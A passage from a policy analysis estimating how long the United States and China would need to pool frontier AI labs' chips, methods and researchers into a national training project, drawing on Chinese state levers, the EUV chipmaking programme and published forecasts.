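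But the state has also invested in DeepSeek's competitors. In July a fund linked to China's national social security fund became a shareholder in Moonshot AI, according to a notice on the Chinese portal iFeng, and state investors in several cities had already backed Z.ai. If officials had chosen a single national developer, they would have less reason to finance its competitors.

DeepSeek still has to buy its own chips. The rising price of Nvidia's best chips was one reason it doubled the size of its second round, according to the summary of The Information's reporting. The $15.8 billion would cover only about five months of Anthropic's current spending on compute. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026).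 Huawei rates each chip at about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, so the cluster would equal roughly 80,000 H100s. That would be large for a company of DeepSeek's size, but the Ulanqab site that ByteDance may be using should be nearly five times as powerful by late 2027.

The list of investors suggests the same thing. It includes Tencent, NetEase, Meituan and the phone maker vivo, but Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and Huawei do not appear as direct investors in the second round. Some of the internet companies that invested plan to do business with DeepSeek, but no public account of the deal mentions handing over chips or researchers. DeepSeek is a favoured firm for now, but it would become the core of a national effort if the state told its larger rivals to supply it with chips and people.

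### How hard the firms compete

Those rivals have spent heavily to take customers from one another. In May 2024 ByteDance launched its Doubao models, priced far below the market rate. Within a week Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97 percent, and Baidu made two of its models free. The companies could afford this because they expected developers who used their models to also pay for their cloud services.

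The firms compete just as hard for ordinary users. Before the Lunar New Year holiday in February 2026, Tencent gave away 1 billion yuan ($150 million) through its Yuanbao chatbot, and Alibaba committed 3 billion yuan to a campaign for its Qwen app. Tencent's messaging service, WeChat, then restricted links to the promotions, including those for Yuanbao. An order to give up chips for a national project would leave less computing power for these apps. If Alibaba had to slow its chatbot down for three months while ByteDance did not, many of its users might leave and never come back. Each company would therefore want proof that the others were giving up as much.

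The firms also recruit from one another. Xiaomi hired Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, to lead its AI team, and Tencent made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist in December 2025. The same month, ByteDance told staff it would spend 35 percent more on bonuses. Chinese employers can enforce non-compete agreements for up to two years if they pay the former employee. Chinese media reported in 2024 that Alibaba had begun arbitration against Zhou Chang, a leading Qwen researcher who had left for ByteDance. A national project would have to persuade or order companies to waive these agreements. Each company would also worry that its best people would not return afterwards.

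Huawei has a different conflict of interest, because it sells Ascend chips to companies that compete with its cloud business and its Pangu models. A customer that orders 50,000 chips gives Huawei an early look at its plans, and if it also wants help with its software, it may have to show Huawei's engineers how its models work. In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI alleged that Huawei had built one of its Pangu models from Alibaba's Qwen, which Huawei denied. Whether or not the allegation was true, it shows why a rival might hesitate to put unreleased weights on a cluster that Huawei runs.

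This would matter a great deal in a joint run, because Huawei is the obvious supplier of a large domestic cluster. The carriers could operate the cluster, and Huawei's engineers could repair the chips without access to the weights. This arrangement would reassure the developers but slow down repairs whenever a fault involved both the chip and the model.

### What model and chip makers have done together

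Model and chip makers have made some attempts to cooperate. In July 2025 the developer StepFun and about ten chip and infrastructure companies announced the Model-Chip Ecosystem Innovation Alliance at a conference in Shanghai. Its first members included the AI chip makers Huawei, Cambricon, Moore Threads, Biren and Enflame. The members wanted models and chips to suit one another from the start, so that developers could rely less on Nvidia.

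The alliance's first result was modest but useful. StepFun designed its Step 3 model to run efficiently on Chinese chips, and Huawei and several other members got it working on their own chips. The alliance has not announced a jointly trained model. Only one of its founding members was a frontier developer, so it did not have to settle the hardest question for a national project, which is how Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would share their methods.

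A better-known example of cooperation came in June 2026, when a team in Shenzhen further trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. The Shenzhen government's original announcement puts a team from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute first, though news reports often treat the project as Huawei's. The announcement lists Huawei as one of several partners, along with the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology and a local big-data institute. It does not list DeepSeek, whose consent the team did not need because the weights were public.

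The team updated every weight during post-training, which teaches a finished model to follow instructions and do particular tasks. The cluster had at least 1,000 chips, according to *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026). The financial site JRJ reports that the chips did useful work at more than 30 percent of their rated speed. At 30 percent, 1,000 of them would do about as much work as 600 H100s at 40 percent of their rated speed.

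This is good evidence that outside engineers can take a large Chinese model and continue training it on Chinese hardware. It is weaker evidence about a frontier training run, because the team did not attempt the first, much longer phase of training. The partnership was also a poor test of cooperation between rivals, because universities and a chip supplier had little to lose by helping one another.

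DeepSeek has since helped Huawei more directly. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that on December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models on Ascend chips. Other Chinese companies can now copy solutions that DeepSeek worked out while serving its own customers. This could save a national project weeks of work on reinforcement learning, although DeepInfer does not cover the training itself. Chinese firms seem to share most easily when a company can decide what to publish without waiting for a rival to give something back.

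### What the state can make firms do

The government has several ways to pressure AI companies, but has mostly used them to stop a company from doing something and far less often to extract expertise.

#### Special shares

A state entity can buy a tiny stake in a private company that comes with special rights. In April 2021 an investor linked to China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. A similar investor bought 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary in January 2023.

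A director can learn about a company's plans early and object to them. The state's larger holding in DeepSeek seems to bring less influence, since no public account mentions a board seat or a veto. But one director out of three cannot order engineers to work for a competitor. Officials have used these shares mainly to influence what people can read and watch, and they would need to negotiate new rights to use them for a training project.

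#### Party committees

Chinese companies must allow the Communist Party to organize among their staff, and most large technology companies have a Party committee. In April 2018 regulators permanently closed a popular joke app that ByteDance owned. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologized, promised to strengthen the Party's work in the company, and said it would expand its team of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

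In that case ByteDance not only stopped an activity but also hired thousands of reviewers for a purpose the state cared about. Officials could see whether the reviewers were at work and whether forbidden jokes still appeared. A Party committee could identify good researchers, pass on an order and appeal to members' loyalty. But it would have trouble telling whether a researcher had shared the most useful result of the past year or only the third most useful.

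#### Regulatory campaigns

The campaign that began in November 2020 with Ant's cancelled share sale showed that Beijing could stop almost any business plan. Under pressure from the campaign, Tencent set aside 100 billion yuan for social programmes in 2021 and Alibaba promised the same amount by 2025, though no law required either sum. A similar campaign could probably make companies lend chips, since officials can count chips as easily as money.

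Research would be harder to get this way. Companies under attack cut costs and avoided risks, but a frontier training run needs staff who report failures honestly and try ideas that may not work. DeepSeek may be easier to influence now because it is preparing to list in Shanghai, with CITIC Securities as adviser. Liang knows what happened to Ant, so regulators would not need to make a threat.

#### Guidance on buying chips

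According to the Financial Times, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia designed for China. Such guidance can move firms toward the same hardware, which would make a joint training run simpler.

It can also slow down the developers it is supposed to help. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Even with Huawei engineers in its office, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run on them, and it went back to Nvidia's chips for training. Huawei's newer chips may do better, and the planned cluster in Inner Mongolia will be a much larger test.

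#### Limits on travel

In March 2025 The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely and that High-Flyer was holding their passports. Shortly before, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese officials were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid trips to the United States.

These limits can stop people from taking what they know to a foreign company, but they cannot make anyone work hard for a national project. They also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from coming home, which would hurt the project later.

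#### Competition law

China's antimonopoly regulator can block mergers of technology companies. In July 2021 it stopped Tencent from combining Huya and DouYu, two video-game streaming sites, and ordered the company to give up exclusive music licences within 30 days. Competition law has therefore forced a company to share a valuable asset with its rivals. But the music already existed, its owners could license it to anyone, and Tencent did not have to explain how it made anything.

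The same law would be a smaller obstacle to pooling than American antitrust law. It allows agreements between competitors to improve technology or develop new products, as long as the firms can show that competition will not suffer severely and that consumers will benefit. A full merger would need a review of up to 180 days, but the regulator reports to the central government and could approve it much faster. China also has no equivalent of America's state attorneys general.

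In a war, China's National Defence Mobilization Law of 2010 would add a power that the US government lacks. It would let the state requisition civilian property, such as a computing cluster, with compensation, and require men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to perform defence duties. These duties are supporting the armed forces, dealing with war damage and keeping order, so officials would have to stretch the wording to cover model training.

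### The secret chipmaking programme

The best example of Chinese organizations pooling their most valuable knowledge comes from chipmaking. The Dutch company ASML is the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the smallest patterns on advanced chips, and it has never sold one to China. Reuters reported in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen.

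The programme had been running for about six years. The Central Science and Technology Commission, a top Party body, oversaw it, and Huawei was responsible for fitting the parts together, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre. Asia Times, citing the Reuters investigation, reports that Huawei coordinated companies and state research institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers. Former ASML engineers helped build the machine, and the organizers obtained parts from older ASML machines on the second-hand market. About 100 recent graduates took components apart to learn how to copy them.

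The government offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), Reuters reported. Many Huawei employees slept at their workplace during the week and had limited use of their phones. Managers kept the teams apart, so engineers often knew little about what others in the programme were doing.

The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip when Reuters published its account. Officials were aiming for a working chip in 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. According to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*, a major obstacle was that China had struggled to match the precision mirrors and lenses that the German company Carl Zeiss makes for ASML.

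*Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) reports that the machine had still produced no chips by August 2026. In October Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed its own 15-watt light source, compared with about 250 watts in ASML's first production machines. The start-up's light source is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). The start-up's project suggests that the secret programme has not absorbed all Chinese work on EUV.

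Huawei also finances Chinese suppliers of ordinary chipmaking machines and urges the chip manufacturer SMIC to use their equipment, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*. The most important of these machines contains Zeiss lenses that only ASML is supposed to receive. So even where the state and Huawei can organize domestic companies, they sometimes depend on a foreign part.

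#### How far it resembles a joint training run

The EUV programme is organized much like a joint run. Separate companies and institutes contribute expertise to one machine, a single company coordinates the technical work, and a Party body can settle disputes. The programme shows that China can sustain such an arrangement for years and get skilled people to accept secrecy and hard conditions. Beijing could presumably set up a similar command structure for AI within weeks, because the commission already exists.

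The participants in the EUV project had much better reasons to cooperate than AI companies would. One institute could work on optics and another on the light source without either revealing a product to a competitor. No Chinese company had an EUV business to lose, and Huawei badly needed the machine because American export controls had cut it off from the best foreign chip factories. In an AI project, Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek would all bring competing models. The project's leader would have to reject most of their designs, and the companies whose designs were rejected would have helped to build a model that might take their customers.

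Separating the teams would also work less well in AI. Engineers can build a mirror to an exact specification without knowing how the light source works. In a training run, a fault in the data may look like a fault in the chips, and separated teams that cannot talk to each other will take longer to find the cause. A national AI project could keep its military applications secret from most staff, but the core training team would need to see nearly everything.

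The EUV schedule is a poor guide to how long pooling in AI would take. Most of the EUV delay comes from physical parts that nobody in China has yet made well enough, whereas Chinese companies already know how to train strong models. ASML took about 18 years to get from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. If China does it in about five, it will have done very well, partly because ASML had shown which approach worked. A Chinese AI project would have less to copy once it reached the frontier, and would depend more on researchers being willing to share their best ideas with former rivals.

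## How long each country would need

China's secret chipmaking programme is too different from AI training to indicate how long pooling would take, but many other cases in both countries have usable dates. This estimate covers the time from when a country's leaders or its labs decide to pool until the first model trained on the combined compute has finished training. Testing and release would take additional time.

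### What can happen at once

A pooling project has six stages: getting legal authority, taking control of the chips, preparing common software and network links, transferring weights and methods, building a working team, and completing the first run.

The four middle stages can go on at the same time, but most of the work in them has to wait for authority. American labs that exchanged secrets too early would risk an antitrust suit. A Chinese company has little reason to hand over a cluster until Beijing has decided who will run the project and who will pay. The training run then has to wait for all four middle stages. The total is therefore:

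time needed = authority + longest of (chips, software and links, weights and methods, team) + run

If the software takes six months, getting the chips in one month instead of four does not start the joint run any sooner, although the lead lab could use them for other work in the meantime. The stages partly depend on each other, because engineers need a large cluster to finish testing the software. The software figures below include time for those tests.

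### Short and long estimates

The table gives a short and a long duration, in months, for each stage. A dagger (†) marks a figure that comes from a dated case or a published waiting time. The other figures are judgements.

| Stage | US, shared access | US, joint run | US, full merger | China, shared access | China, joint run | China, full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and legal authority | 0.5†–3† | 3†–11† | 6–18 | 0.5–2 | 1–4 | 1–6† |
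| Control of chips | 1†–3 | 1†–4 | 1–6 | 1–2† | 2†–6 | 2†–15† |
| Software and links | 1–2 | 2–6 | 2–6 | 1–3 | 3–10† | 3–10† |
| Weights and methods | 0–1 | 1–3 | 1–4 | 0†–1 | 1–4 | 1–6 |
| Working team | 0–1 | 2–8† | 4–12 | 0–1 | 2–6 | 4–12 |
| First run | 3–5 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 3–5 | 4–7 | 4–7 |
| Total | 4.5–11 | 9–25 | 14–36 | 4.5–10 | 8–21 | 9–28 |

The totals assume that everything goes well or that everything goes slowly, so the real time would probably fall somewhere between.

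The legal figures for an American joint run come from two voluntary agreements, on medical supplies in 2020 and on nuclear fuel in 2025 and 2026. Three months may be too optimistic, because the medical agreement was only a framework. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not activate its plan for protective equipment until December 8, 2020, nearly four months after the agreement took effect and nearly seven after the May 12 *Federal Register* notice that opened the process. AI labs could avoid the extra delay only if they settled who would contribute what while negotiating the agreement.

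Borrowing chips is much quicker. A supplier ordinarily has two or three weeks to answer a priority order under the Defense Production Act. Elon Musk went from calling Anthropic "evil" to doing business with it in three months, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). When SpaceX and Anthropic announced their deal in May, Anthropic expected to have more than 220,000 Nvidia chips "within the month" (Axios, *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX*, 2026).

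For China, the estimate of two months for chips is based on the 2021 crackdown on bitcoin mining, and the estimate of 15 months is based on the transfer of the carriers' phone masts to China Tower. The six months for approving a merger is the antimonopoly regulator's 180-day limit. Published weights take about an hour to download, which rounds to zero months. The ten months for software is based on Google's reproduction of Olmo 3, a small and fully published model, and includes training. The American software estimates are lower because a US project could use only Nvidia chips.

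An American team could wait an average of eight months for Top Secret clearances. The shortest estimate for a full merger is also eight months, with four to build a team and four to train the model. Google took nearly as long, seven and a half months, from merging its two labs to announcing Gemini. The four months for training are based on Berg and Ho's assumption of a 100-day run, plus time for trial runs and restarts.

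### One path for each country

Suppose that on January 1, 2027, several American labs agree to a joint run and the Energy Department sponsors a voluntary agreement. If this takes as long as the nuclear fuel agreement did, the labs would get legal protection on December 1. By then they would have spent 11 months moving their own code to a common set of chips and ordering fibre, but would not yet have shown one another their methods.

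They then need one month to free the chips, two to transfer weights and methods, three to form a team, and four to agree on a design and test it across their clusters. These steps run in parallel, so the training run starts after four months, on April 1, 2028. With trial runs and some restarts, it lasts five months and ends on September 1, for a total of 11 + 4 + 5 = 20 months. This assumes that most of the training is unclassified. If everyone needed a Top Secret clearance and applied only after the agreement was in place, forming the team would take eight months and the total would rise to 24.

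In China, suppose that on the same day a Party commission tells the leading developers and state carriers to prepare a joint training run on Huawei's chips. By March 1, two months later, it has chosen a lead developer and settled how to compensate the others. Four tasks then proceed at the same time. Freeing enough large clusters takes four months, transferring methods takes two, and forming a team takes four. Preparing the software takes six, because many of the researchers have worked mainly with Nvidia's chips and DeepSeek's attempt to train on Huawei's failed in 2025. The run therefore starts on September 1 and takes five months, ending on February 1, 2028, 13 months after the commission's order.

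China finishes seven months earlier on these assumptions. It saves nine months on legal authority and loses two of them on software.

### Consent, emergency and preparation

The next table repeats the calculation under three conditions. Each sum adds the months for authority, the slowest of the middle stages, and the run, in that order. In the peacetime consent row, the companies are willing and nobody is in a great hurry. In the emergency row, the public strongly supports the project. The last row assumes that a crisis sets off a plan that officials and companies have already prepared.

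| Condition | US, shared access | US, joint run | US, full merger | China, shared access | China, joint run | China, full merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime consent | 3 + 1 + 4 = 8 | 11 + 4 + 5 = 20 | 15 + 9 + 5 = 29 | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 2 + 6 + 5 = 13 | 6 + 10 + 5 = 21 |
| Emergency | 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 | 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 5 + 4 = 15 | 0.5 + 1 + 3 = 4.5 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 |
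| Prepared plan | 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 | 0.5 + 0.5 + 3 = 4 | 0.5 + 2 + 4 = 6.5 | 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 |

An emergency helps the United States more than China, because most of the American delay is legal. The ten-month figure for a joint run depends on the labs working out the details at the same time as the voluntary agreement. If they did so afterwards, as officials did in 2020, getting legal authority would take seven months and the total would be 14 months.

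Preparation would remove most of the remaining difference, but a signed agreement would be far from enough. Officials would need a plan that named the clusters, cloud contracts would need clauses for recalling chips, and the labs would need to keep a shared version of their training software and test it regularly. With a standing agreement but no detailed plan, the government might still lose the nearly four months that FEMA took in 2020. A joint run would then take about nine months, hardly faster than starting from nothing in an emergency.

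The preparations would also go out of date. Voluntary agreements expire after five years, and the medical agreement was due to end in August 2025, according to FEMA. Training software would need updating far more often, because labs keep changing their chips and model designs.

The time needed for shared access varies least between the conditions, because the training run takes up most of it. The lead lab would also benefit well before that run ended, since it could use borrowed chips for experiments or reinforcement learning within weeks of getting them. A government could shorten any of these runs by training a smaller model, but it would lose part of the advantage it had pooled the chips to get.

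### How much AI agents could speed this up

AI agents already write most of the code at leading labs, but estimates of how much faster this makes the work differ widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares several. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR considers this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated an average speedup of four times, which may well be too high.

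In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimate was that programmers were working at twice their normal speed, with the gain above normal speed doubling every five months. On that trend, they would be working at about 2.7 times normal speed by early December.

Suppose half the software stage is writing and checking code, which agents accelerate, and half is testing on large clusters, which they do not. At 2.7 times normal speed, the four months in the American peacetime path become:

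2 + 2 ÷ 2.7 = 2.7 months

However, the American run would start only one month earlier, because building the team takes three months. In the Chinese path, the software stage would fall from six months to 4.1, so the run could start almost two months earlier. Agents could therefore save China more time than the United States, even if China's coding models were somewhat worse. The tests would still be needed even if programming took no time.

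Agents can do much less to speed up the legal steps. An agent can draft a voluntary agreement in an hour, but the notice periods would still apply and the attorney general would still have to make the finding. In a merger, agents can read every lease and loan contract, but they cannot make Microsoft or a lender agree to new terms. Owners may also delay to get a better price.

Trust between the companies could even become harder to establish, because the best coding agents belong to companies that would take part in the project. OpenAI's engineers might have to let Anthropic's Claude read their training code, or use a different tool from the other engineers. Agents could check that each company had supplied the chips it promised, but they would have more trouble proving that a research team had shared its best ideas.

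### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known published timetable for pooling comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional story of how AI might develop, with invented companies in place of real ones. In the story, China's leader starts to nationalize AI research in mid-2026. The companies begin by sharing ideas while they finish their existing work. By the end of the year they also share model weights and divide tasks among their data centres, and after about a year all the best researchers have joined a collective led by "DeepCent", the leading Chinese firm.

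This schedule is plausible. The firms in the story start dividing up work after about six months, compared with eight months before a joint run starts in the Chinese peacetime path above. A full merger would have its team and chips in place after seven months in an emergency and 16 in peacetime, and the year in the story falls between the two.

The scenario also contains a clever way around local resistance. China does not have to collect its old chips from hundreds of sites, because it sends 80 percent of new ones to a single zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. If a country's stock grows by a factor *g* and a share *s* of the new chips goes to one site, that site ends up with this share of the total:

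*s* × (*g* − 1) ÷ *g*

In the story, China's stock of chips doubles and the zone gets 80 percent of the new ones, so it holds 40 percent of the total. China's official AI computing capacity actually grew 146 percent in the year to September 2026. If 80 percent of that growth had gone to one site, that site would now hold about 47 percent of the national total. The American government could similarly use priority orders to direct new Nvidia chips to one project. Either country would need a site with enough power and would have to disappoint the companies that had ordered the chips.

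*AI 2027* is more optimistic about software. In its scenario, China's mix of chips makes its training code slow and unreliable, but an AI model stolen from the leading American lab fixes most of the problems within weeks, faster than the table's low estimate of three months. Such a quick fix would require China to have a coding agent much better than any it had built itself, and enough spare cluster time to test the agent's work.

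During the same period, the American government in the story only makes a contingency plan. Officials consider using the Defense Production Act to take data centres from trailing companies and give them to the leader, whose share of world compute would rise from 20 to 50 percent. That would multiply its compute by 2.5, worth about a year of growth at the current pace. The story gives no estimate of how long the transfer would take, but predicts a "huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might in effect ban frontier training outside its own project by monopolizing compute, without nationalizing any company, but lawyers dispute whether the act allows this.

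#### What has happened since

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues compared the story with events. They judged that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed, but that China's consolidation had "not yet happened". They added that they are not China experts but would probably have heard if it had.

Slower progress might explain the delay so far. In the scenario, published in April 2025, consolidation starts about 15 months later. If AI progress runs at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted speed, consolidation would start between September 2026 and January 2027. But political decisions need not keep pace with technology. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through the economy and are not aiming for AGI. If that is right, Beijing has little reason to take chips away from companies that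 are putting AI to use.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has since recommended nearly the opposite of consolidation. Its *AI 2040* proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't show that the group now expects governments to keep companies separate. One reader complained in a comment that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the labs, which the reader thought lawful and politically attractive.

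### Other forecasts

Most other forecasts are about whether a government will take charge, not how quickly it could combine the labs. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked six professional forecasters and five policy experts to predict who would build the first AI to reach an advanced milestone called AIR-10. The group gave a government-led project a 34 percent chance of building it, assuming it was first developed in the United States by 2035. The average 90 percent confidence interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

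The participants thought a consortium was the most likely form, at 14 percent, followed by a single private contractor at 9 percent, a nationalized company at 4 percent and legal compulsion at 3 percent. These estimates fit the law fairly well, since a consortium could use a voluntary agreement, while the government would struggle to compel research.

In late 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 20 percent chance that the US government would take control of at least one American AI company or project before 2029 (*Will the US government take control of any US AI company*, 2025). In mid-2026, a prediction market put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 40 percent, according to Octagon AI. Control of one company would count, so the chance of pooling several labs must be lower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) includes the question of how a national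 project would absorb the other developers in its list of about 400 for further research.

### Could American firms move faster?

The 20-month estimate for the United States may give too much weight to the law. Five companies own most of the country's AI chips, and a handful of chief executives could agree to combine them in a week. They have already shown they can put aside a quarrel when they need something. In early 2026, Anthropic's revenue and usage were growing at an annual rate of 80-fold, according to Axios, when it had planned for tenfold. It soon rented a data centre from a man who had called the company evil.

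Willing labs could also skip the voluntary agreement and rely on the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which does not require prior approval but leaves some risk of lawsuits. If the negotiations took two months, the total would be 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 months, faster than the Chinese path.

This objection is convincing if the labs train a new model from scratch. It is weaker if they want to hand over existing weights or stop separate research, because the act generally does not protect those terms. The SpaceX deal is also better evidence about chips than about research, because it did not require either company to share its methods.

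### Could China move more slowly?

The 13-month Chinese path has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that companies and local officials do what Beijing asks. Beijing's instructions are not always consistent, so local officials can follow whichever one suits their budgets. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* reports that the central government has warned against "blind" construction of data centres, but has also endorsed building somewhat ahead of demand and encouraged local governments to speed up.

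Even state-controlled companies can take a long time to combine their assets. If developers and carriers handed over their clusters as slowly as the carriers transferred their masts, a joint run would take 2 + 15 + 5 = 22 months, two more than the American path. That estimate is probably too pessimistic for a top-priority project, because a joint run needs only a few of the largest clusters and Beijing could add new chips to them directly.

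A bad technical order, like the advice that led to DeepSeek's failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, is a more serious risk. If Beijing required the national project to use Huawei's chips and the first five-month run failed at the end, a second attempt would bring the total to 18 months, even if every company obeyed immediately.
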